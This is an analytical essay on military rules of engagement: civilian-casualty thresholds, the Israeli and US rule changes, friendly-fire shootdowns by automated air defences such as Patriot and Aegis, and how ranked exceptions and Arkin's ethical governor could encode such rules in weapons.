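The difficult part is recognising hostile intent. Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention. Their possible signs include aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile and illuminating someone with radar, but they say no checklist can settle the matter. They also suggest ways to test a stranger's intentions, such as calling on the radio, changing course to see whether the other side follows, and illuminating it with fire-control radar. The last test is also listed, in almost the same words, as a sign of hostility, so two ships could both follow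 the handbook and each conclude that the other was about to attack. In the battery example, the friendly reply from the incoming object is evidence against hostile intent, so the crew must decide what the object is before it knows which rule applies. US Patriot missile crews faced that problem in Iraq in 2003.

Self-defence depends on what the other side does, but once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members without waiting for a threat. The declaration helps less when fighters blend in with civilians, because soldiers often cannot tell who belongs to the force. Gaston (2017) describes the result in Afghanistan, where most international soldiers who fired did so after an ambush or a bomb, or when a suspected suicide bomber sped towards a checkpoint. Their authority typically came from self-defence or the related rules on hostile acts and hostile intent,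 so a rule that began as an exception had become the usual basis for killing.

States disagree about whether a commander may restrict soldiers' right to self-defence. US unit commanders may limit individual self-defence by their troops, because the standing rules treat a soldier acting as part of a unit as exercising the unit's right. For example, an officer hiding a patrol from a larger enemy force can order everyone to hold fire even if one of them is attacked. Some other countries also let higher authority limit unit self-defence, which the US rules do not. In others, self-defence comes from national law and lies outside the rules of engagement. On that view, a soldier has the same right as any citizen under attack, and an officer cannot suspend it.

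Who can set limits on self-defence depends on whose right it is. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, Colonel Gary Corn criticises how the US rules frame national, unit and individual self-defence, and wants to base them on the public authority to use force. If soldiers shoot on behalf of the state, the state can set conditions on when they shoot. This matters for automated weapons because a machine has no life of its own to defend, so any self-defence rule in its software can only be a power that somebody delegated.

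### Numbers that decide who may approve a strike

In planned attacks, senior leaders keep control mainly by withholding authority. In the US rules, supplemental measures 001 to 099 need the Defense Secretary's approval, 100 to 199 need a combatant commander's, and commanders below that level may use the rest unless a higher level withholds them. In the Sanremo model, drafters can mark a rule as retained by a named commander. The rule then has no effect until that commander activates it for a single case or for a set period, area or mission.

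Rules for air strikes often set a threshold for the number of civilians whom planners expect to die. Cole and colleagues list several limits that a commander may add to those in the law, including a ban on strikes expected to kill children or more than a specified number of people. If a strike is expected to exceed the threshold, it may be banned, or the officer may have to ask someone more senior.

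Suppose an army's staff has planned ten strikes and expects them to kill 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14 civilians, 39 in all. A colonel may approve strikes with no expected civilian deaths, a general may approve those with up to five, and the defence minister decides on the rest. The minister then raises the colonel's limit to five and the general's to ten.

| Who decides | Strikes before the change | Expected deaths | Strikes after the change | Expected deaths |
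|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| General | 4 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Minister | 3 | 29 | 1 | 14 |

Six of the ten decisions have moved to someone more junior, although the minister has not ordered any strikes or altered any estimates. If the general used to refuse half of the strikes that the colonel now approves, more people will die without any document recording a decision to kill them.

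A strike under the limit can still be unlawful, and the colonel has to refuse it if it is. The law of war prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Three deaths, though well within the limit, could be excessive in an attack on one courier, while 14 might not be in an attack on a large missile store.

The limit also depends on an estimate of civilian deaths that the colonel's own staff may have made, and a colonel with a limit of five has a reason to prefer an estimate of five to one of six. A limit per strike needs a second limit on the total. Otherwise, a colonel who approved four strikes a day, each expected to kill five civilians, would expect to kill 140 in a week without anyone more senior having agreed to that many deaths.

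Cole and colleagues add that such limits do not generally apply in self-defence. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a similar divide in US practice in Africa. Deliberate strikes went through several layers of vetting, which reached the executive branch under President Biden, whereas the combatant command could typically authorise defensive strikes itself. An officer who describes a strike as defensive can therefore avoid both the numerical limit and review by the people who set it.

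### Israel's order of October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel, the Israeli military sharply raised a limit of this kind. According to Ynetnews' account of a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, the order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of targets in Gaza that risked up to 20 civilian lives each. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had been zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more.

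The order also covered junior fighters whom the military had not previously considered worth a strike. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) reports that officers could target rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. The high command approved some strikes that put as many as 100 civilians at risk, and in November 2023 it halved the limit for low-level targets, according to agency reporting in Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Daily Sabah (2024) reported that the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians at risk, so for a time officers had only a limit for each strike.

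Israel's military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods. It also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians and makes no effort to follow the law, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. The first part of that answer is coherent, since a state can lawfully relax a limit that was stricter than the law. Whether Israel did so lawfully depends on the military advantage expected from each strike, which the number 20 does not measure. The same article describes a strike without warning that killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

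Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the investigation used the London-based monitor's data to show the effect of the change. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which fits a higher limit. But a military that drops far more bombs will also kill large groups more often even if the limit stays the same, so the count alone can't isolate the order's effect.

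A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. German defenders of *Kriegsraison* reasoned similarly, but they wanted necessity to override the law itself, whereas Israel says it loosened only its own policy.

### When allies have different rules

A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on the forces it contributes to a coalition. Some countries' laws, for example, restrict the use of deadly force to defend property, and some governments accept fewer civilian deaths than the law of war would allow. Cole and colleagues urge governments to tell their partners about such restrictions and provide a form for listing each partner's rules side by side. They would rather allies negotiated over their differences than settled for only what every partner already permits.

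The US standing rules also set out which rules take precedence in a coalition. American troops under a foreign commander follow the coalition's rules if the Defense Secretary has ordered it, and they keep their right of self-defence. If the coalition's rules seem inconsistent with that right, the troops refer the question up the US chain of command and follow US rules until they get an answer. American troops who fight beside allies but under US command should try to agree on common rules with them. If they can't, they follow US rules and tell the allies before the operation begins.

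Suppose an American battery and an allied battery guard the same airfield, and a missile is heading for the allied soldiers' camp. The American commander may defend the battery and other US forces nearby. Defending foreign troops is collective self-defence, which only the President or the Defense Secretary can authorise. If neither has done so and the mission's rules do not cover the camp, the American crew may have no authority to fire, even if it has the only clear shot. A shared radar network would make this worse, because both crews would see the missile and each might assume the other was free to fire.

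Caveats can also fail to protect the people they seem meant to protect. If a strike is expected to kill four civilians, a coalition commander can assign it to an ally whose rules allow up to five civilian deaths instead of one whose rules allow none. The civilians still die, even though each force obeys its own rules and the stricter government avoids direct responsibility.

### What the United States changed in 2025 and 2026

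During the Obama administration, a strike in Yemen or Somalia needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, according to a leaked 2013 study that CBS News describes. Planners had to confirm the target's identity with two independent forms of intelligence, and a single objection stopped the operation. A senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were the same as those from Obama's second term.

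Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that moved many of these decisions down to commanders and widened the range of people they could target. Senior officers could strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation, according to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Military leaders had complained that White House involvement made them too slow to strike targets before they moved. Hegseth confirmed the change on social media, Dan Lamothe of the Washington Post reported. An official who spoke to CBS News thought the new process could weaken terrorist groups faster but would also raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

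It is much less clear what changed for the war with Iran in 2026. On 2 March, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", but the slogan does not show which rules, if any, he had removed. Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026) describes a campaign that had hit thousands of targets within its first days. Military.com's *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) suggests judging the promise by whether the rules became clearer and more effective, and warns that without an explanation people will hear it as "fewer rules".

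Eleven days later Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies", which led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether he was calling for war crimes. An order to leave no survivors is unlawful at every layer. On 26 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and so ran the war, told his forces in a memo to distinguish people who fight from those who do not in "every strike" and "every engagement". His spokesman called the memo a general reminder, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). It restated the law without openly contradicting the Secretary, but a soldier who had heard both men could reasonably wonder which of them to follow.

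The people who check the rules also changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Hegseth defended the removals as a way to prevent "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief" and said he wanted the best possible lawyers. Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026) reports that a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the group.

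Critics connect these changes to deaths in Iran. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm, War in Iran* (2026), sent by a group of senators in April, lists strikes for which US forces were or may have been responsible. The worst hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 175 children and teachers, according to the letter. Just Security's *Dangers of Hegseth's Warfighter Ethos* argues that contempt for legal limits creates the conditions for such errors, even accidental ones. The link to rules of engagement is hard to establish. If the planners did not know that the building was a school, a limit on expected civilian deaths would not have stopped them. Civilian-harm teams might have stopped them, because their job is to question targets, so the loss of those teams is the more plausible part of the critics' case.

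### Should commanders write the exceptions?

Commanders know things that ministers and diplomats do not, such as when friendly aircraft usually return or whether a village has emptied. The US standing rules call rules of engagement a tool that "can never substitute for their sound judgment". Commanders also answer for the results within the chain of command. Their operations staff draft US rules with help from military lawyers, and the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) says the lawyers should learn about weapons and plans and the officers should learn the law. Commanders do not always want looser rules. In his memo, Admiral Cooper argued that a force that keeps to the law is "more lethal, not less".

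The case against letting armed forces write these rules starts from the commander's job, which is to win and to bring the troops home. A tighter rule may get the commander's soldiers killed today, while most of its benefit goes to civilians on the other side. The pressure to loosen the rules grows in wartime, when officers are grieving and angry and the enemy is breaking the rules. In Israel, the limit on how many civilians a strike could put at risk had rarely reached 10, but it rose to 20 within hours of an attack.

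But the Israeli order came from the top of the military, and in the United States a civilian secretary loosened the approval rules. Having a minister write the exceptions instead of a colonel therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the minister is fighting the same war and may also face an angry public.

Speed is a good reason to let commanders invoke exceptions but a weaker reason to let them write exceptions, because someone else can usually write them weeks before they are needed. After a surprise on the scale of the 7 October attack, though, the old limits may not fit the new war. A commander could then be allowed to loosen a limit for 72 hours, after which the old limit would return unless a civilian authority renewed the change in writing.

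## What happened when automated air defences and human procedures conflicted?

Air defence crews have long relied on exceptions written in advance, because an incoming missile may leave them a minute or less to act. Their computers can also select and engage targets. Air defence accidents are therefore the best operational evidence of what happens when people and machines work under the same exceptions.

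### How crews set precedence in advance

A senior commander sets the default with a weapons control order. The United States and its NATO allies use three such orders, though navies often say "weapons safe" instead of "weapons hold".

| Order | What crews may fire at | Effect on an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only attackers, in self-defence, or targets that a superior orders them to engage | Safe unless it seems to be attacking |
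| Weapons tight | Only tracks they have identified as hostile | Safe until someone identifies it as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any track they have not identified as friendly | At risk |

Commanders can give different orders for different kinds of target, such as weapons hold for aeroplanes and weapons free for ballistic missiles. The classification of a track then determines which order applies to it. A crew can fire in self-defence under all three orders, even weapons hold.

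Crews also choose how much the computer does. In semi-automatic mode, a human must approve each engagement (human in the loop), while in automatic mode the computer can fire without approval as a human supervises and can intervene (human on the loop). Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based missile defence system, and Aegis, the combat system that links radar, computers and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, have both modes.

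Aegis crews can load conditional rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. An invented example is "engage any track that is within 20 nautical miles, is flying towards the ship at more than 500 knots and gives no friendly reply". The captain approves the statements and decides whether a match leads to an automatic shot or only alerts the crew. Each statement is an exception rule with a numerical trigger. Only a person watching the screen can take into account something the rule leaves out, such as a friendly jet that is due back.

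Two commands can stop an engagement. A cease-fire order prevents new shots but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight if they can.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the object through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

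The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules of engagement. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado was therefore outside the battery's mission until the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which triggered the self-defence exception. A weapons hold order would not have protected the Tornado, because such an order still allows self-defence.

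The criteria in the Patriot computer covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and an aircraft making an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Whoever chose them had at least as much influence over this engagement as the commanders who issued the self-defence rule.

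The crew could have waited before firing, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. Battalion headquarters might have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

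The Tornado's crew had a procedure for a failed IFF system but did not know that theirs had failed. The most likely cause of the failure was a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board says the Patriot system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. Under that classification, the battery needed no exception to fire, because shooting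 down ballistic missiles was its ordinary task.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a superior ordered the battery that shot down the F/A-18 only to make its launchers ready, and that the system fired once they were ready because it was in automatic mode. If he is right, an order to prepare had the same effect as permission to shoot, and the person who could most easily have prevented the shot did not realise that the order would cause it.

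The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms, nearly a third, would be friendly aircraft. At one mistake in 1,000 flights, the share would be more than four in five. Software and rules that are fairly safe during a missile barrage can therefore be very dangerous when the sky is full of returning jets.

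The board recommended more operator oversight and control. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Greater operator control might have saved the Tornado, but it takes time that crews would not have in the heavy attacks the Army had designed the automatic protocol to handle.

In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The battery had wrongly tracked the jet, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Such tracking can signal hostile intent, so this error probably gave the pilot grounds for self-defence.

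### USS Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the USS Vincennes made a different kind of mistake. In 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired, and its automatic close-in gun was on standby. The Navy then put more emphasis on captains' duty to defend their ships before an attacker could strike.

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes, a cruiser with an early version of Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the airliner did not answer their radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers approved firing two missiles in self-defence, and all 290 people on the airliner died. A former naval officer told the American Homefront Project (2025) that sailors watching the display thought they saw an F-14 descending to attack.

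The ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigators thought stress had led sailors to unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expected. They recommended no action against Rogers, who had relied on what the crew reported.

Rogers could have held fire, and one officer in the control room warned that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later said he had already judged the aircraft harmless. An automatic rule might have done better than the people did, because a rule that required a descending target with no civilian code would not have matched the airliner.

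According to a later theory, the computers were partly to blame. The ships' linked systems had briefly given the airliner two track numbers, then dropped one and reused it for a US aircraft far away that was descending. If Rogers asked about the old number, a sailor could have accurately described the US aircraft instead of the airliner. On that theory, the radar data were correct, but the display made them easy to misread.

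### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Both kinds of failure occurred in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two returning F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser ran air defence for the carrier and its escorts. Hours earlier, the group had struck the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". They then identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile, and the captain invoked the usual exception for an incoming threat.

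The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down that night. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the night's strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

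Several people knew that something was wrong. A voice on the radio circuit called "Stop shooting at us," and a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the crew had taken for an enemy missile. Yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The procedure for stopping was too slow to protect the second jet, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute and only an immediate order could have helped.

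Investigators mostly blamed the captain, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group.

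The investigators judged the captain by all the information available, not only by what he believed. This test is stricter than the one that cleared General Rendulic after the Second World War, which required only honest judgment, and it depends on the quality of the information. The captain had a working radar and, according to the report quoted in The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" suggesting the aircraft were friendly. But others had left him with failing equipment and an incomplete plan. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility and wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk".

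### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM did not identify the weapon and said the cause was under investigation.

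The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. Janes, the defence publisher, described the claim that one fighter shot down all three as uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service also lists the jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), but the listing does not show who identified them as hostile or under which rule. If a pilot fired, rather than the missile battery that "air defences" suggests, the incident may reveal little about automated air defence.

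On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary US assessment described by Pitas and Lang (2026) in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Both terms could refer to either a mistaken identification or a badly written rule.

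### What changed, and where the fault lay

After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy funded a long research programme on how crews make decisions under stress. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft use a test signal after take-off to confirm that its IFF worked, and that cockpit warnings cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

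The American fixes were harder to complete. The Defense Science Board wanted a reliable identification friend or foe (IFF) system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air defence systems. It noted that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed permanently. It expected Patriot to evolve by about 2015 into a successor with all-round radar and better connections, but the United States left that programme before fielding the new system.

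Two decades after the Patriot shootdowns, the Gettysburg investigation found IFF faults in a naval system too. Officials told TWZ that the software problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives.

In all four shootdowns from 1988 to 2024, the main fault was that a crew or a computer mistook an aircraft for a threat. The rules then permitted the shot. None of the published findings proposes taking away a crew's right to defend itself, though the British inquiry thought the Patriot rules did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

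Ranking the rules differently would probably not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The invented battery's rule against firing on tracks that identify themselves as friendly would not have protected the Tornado, which sent no reply. The problem was how the rules treated a missing reply. Both crews faced equipment failures that could make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy that had not answered. An exception could require crews to give a missing reply less weight when they have not recently tested the IFF link, and to look for another sign of hostility before firing. But a Patriot crew that waited for that sign could be killed if the track were a real missile.

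Training made the bad triggers more dangerous, but the crews did not all make the same mistake. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews, in 2003 and 2024, trusted their systems too much, as people also tend to do in experiments on automation. The Vincennes crew, in 1988, would have done better to trust the data on their screens. Telling crews to rely less on the machine would therefore have helped in the first two cases, but on the Vincennes it might have made no difference or even done harm.

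Human approval does not guarantee a better decision either, since people approved the shots at the Tornado, the airliner and the Gettysburg's target. A person who sees only the computer's classification has little basis for rejecting it. Human approval is a much stronger check if the person has separate information, such as a voice link to air traffic controllers or a current list of returning flights.

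Four shootdowns in 36 years cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. Inquiries usually follow disasters, and armed forces do not publish how often an operator stopped a bad automatic shot or an automatic system saved a crew that reacted too slowly. All four shootdowns involved American crews and software with fixed criteria, so they are a weak guide to systems that learn from examples. Even for the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report remains classified.

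## How can exceptions and their order be written into a machine?

Whoever prepares a machine for battle must specify in advance the rules, their order, and what the machine should do when that order does not settle which rule applies.

Programmers usually write an exception inside the rule it limits. "Hold fire without approval" becomes "hold fire without approval unless the track is a missile", and then "unless the track is a missile that sends no friendly reply". After a dozen such changes, few people can read the rule. Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, keeps the rules short and ranks them. When two applicable rules conflict, the higher-ranked one defeats the other. If neither ranks higher, neither conclusion follows.

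### The air defence battery as ranked rules

In this form, the invented battery from the opening section has three rules:

- A (approval): headquarters has not approved → hold fire.
- M (missile): the software classes the track as a missile heading for the battery → fire.
- F (friendly): the track sends the friendly reply → hold fire.

Suppose headquarters accepts the missile rule (M) as a statement of the crew's right to self-defence and ranks it above the approval rule (A), written M > A. Nobody has ranked M against the friendly rule (F). A and F need no ranking because both lead to holding fire. In the three situations below, headquarters has not answered the crew's call.

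| Situation | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software sees a missile heading for the battery, with no friendly reply | A and M | Fire, because M > A |
| The software sees an aircraft passing by, with no friendly reply | A | Hold fire |
| The software sees a missile heading for the battery, with a friendly reply | A, M and F | Undecided |

In the third situation, M defeats A, but M and F block each other. The launcher must still either fire or hold fire, so the designer has to choose a default. Holding fire favours an enemy who copies the friendly signal, and firing endangers a friendly pilot. The designer could refer the case to the crew, but would then need another default in case the crew doesn't answer in time. Choosing to fire or to hold amounts to ranking M against F, even if the designer thinks of it as a technical setting.

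Approval from headquarters would remove A, but M and F would still conflict until somebody added a rule on whether headquarters may approve a shot at a track that sends the friendly reply. Also, if headquarters approves a shot at an enemy bomber, A no longer applies, but none of the three rules requires the machine to fire. A human crew would probably never notice this gap.

Defeasible logic can also express caution about missing information through a "defeater", a rule that blocks a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. For example, a defeater could block M whenever the link that carries friendly replies has not been tested in the past hour. A silent track that looked like a missile would then also be undecided, so the default would apply.

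### Why a better order cannot repair a bad trigger

The missile rule depends on how the software classifies each track. Suppose the battery's radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are missiles, and the software detects 99% of missiles but mistakes 1% of everything else for missiles. It will raise about 5 correct alarms (99% of 5) and about 10 false ones (1% of 995). If the tracks that raise alarms are all heading for the battery and send no friendly reply, most of the targets it fires on under the missile exception will be aircraft.

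Reversing the order of M and A would not help the battery tell missiles from aircraft. With M ranked first, it fires on all 15 tracks, and with A ranked first, it holds fire on all 15, including the real missiles, until headquarters answers. Ranking the friendly rule first would protect aircraft that reply correctly, because the reply is separate evidence, but it would not protect aircraft that don't reply, such as the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

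Better evidence reduces false alarms. If the software misread only 0.1% of other tracks, it would raise about one false alarm for every five correct ones. Adding a second sensor with the original error rates would help even more if both had to agree and their errors were independent. The battery would then average about one false alarm in 10,000 tracks and still catch about 98% of missiles. But two radars may well misread the same steep descent in the same way, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

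### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put such rules into an armed robot dates from the late 2000s. With US Army funding, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a team at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor", a software check between a robot's decision to fire and its weapons. They took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running safely. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the checks, which run in this order:

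1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. The shot must not violate any prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement.
3. At least one obligation in the rules of engagement must require the shot.
4. The robot must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's importance.

If any check fails, the robot does not fire. The third check, which requires an obligation to fire, is unusual because soldiers are often permitted to fire without being obliged to. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that permission alone is not enough for a machine. Requiring an obligation means somebody has specified the targets to attack, which makes responsibility for a death easier to trace.

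In the governor, a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so designers don't have to rank the two. In the battery, A and F would be prohibitions and M would be an obligation. The governor would therefore hold fire in all three situations, even against an obvious missile. To make it fire, a designer would have to write the missile exception into the approval rule.

Arkin and his colleagues justify this caution by arguing that a robot has no life to protect, so it should value civilian lives above its own survival. That is a good argument for a drone flying alone, but the battery has perhaps a hundred soldiers to protect. Their design does not rule out defending soldiers under attack, but somebody would have to write the obligations and prohibitions to allow it.

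One of the governor's sample rules, which forbids the robot to attack a target close to a cultural landmark, shows how much a law can change when it is translated into code. It leaves out the 1954 Hague Convention's exception for military necessity, and it also protects an enemy who is merely near the landmark. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery and held fire because the software counted the cemetery as a landmark. Many people would welcome that result, but it came from a programmer's choice that the treaty did not require.

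#### The override and the record of responsibility

The robot may never set aside a rule by itself. A human may do so after the system warns of the consequences and the human accepts responsibility. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that one person could order the robot not to shoot, but two people would have to approve firing against the governor's advice. Military lawyers would then receive a message so they could review the case.

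The reasoning behind this override conflicts with the law. Arkin and colleagues borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that a leader might override the laws of war when facing an "imminent catastrophe". This idea resembles the general plea of necessity that courts rejected after 1945. Two officers could properly override a rule of engagement that they had the authority to relax, but if they overrode a ban on attacking civilians, the record would be evidence against them.

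The design also requires a record before each mission. The operator must confirm that their training on the prohibitions is up to date, then read each obligation and tick a box to accept it. The system can show how ethicists judged similar missions in the past. Someone must then give final authorisation. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and the engineers who translate them into code.

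#### What the team tested

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation, with made-up figures for the weapons' effects. In a second scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital and a crowded apartment building. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in a nearby taxi. The simulations showed that the software could apply its rules to the facts it received.

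The simulations did not test whether a real robot could obtain those facts. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the governor depends on accurate target recognition, which was then beyond the state of the art in most situations. Sensors and software have improved greatly since, but the simulations do not show that they have improved enough. Arkin also told Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

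### Three later designs

Musandu (2014) thought the governor would block too many legitimate attacks and proposed 14 rules that switch a weapon on or off according to its sensor readings. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) described the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which attaches signed instructions to a machine and checks its acts against them.

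| Design | Who writes the rules | Who may change them | What happens when communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | The author of the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into code | Two people together, for rules from the law of war | The checks can continue on board, but a distant operator cannot override them |
| Switching rules | The weapon's owner | Maintenance staff, with some automatic learning between missions | None of the 14 rules covers this |
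| Advance control directive | A commander with a team of experts | The commander, before deployment | The directive governs the machine until contact returns |
| AULA | A military planner, with an officer's approval | The responsible person, through a formal amendment | Rules stored on board apply, and authority ends at preset limits |

The designs differ most in how they handle conflicts between rules. Musandu does not rank the 14 switching rules. If more than one applies, the weapon cancels any pending action and waits for new sensor readings. This makes the outcome depend on timing. If an aircraft's friendly reply drops out for one radar sweep, an attack rule may be the only one that applies during that sweep, and the weapon would then fire.

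Waiting can also be the wrong response. One of Musandu's rules disarms a weapon that can no longer move, and another destroys it. A breakdown would trigger both rules as written, so the weapon would follow neither and stay armed. A simple test might have exposed the problem, but Musandu wrote no code.

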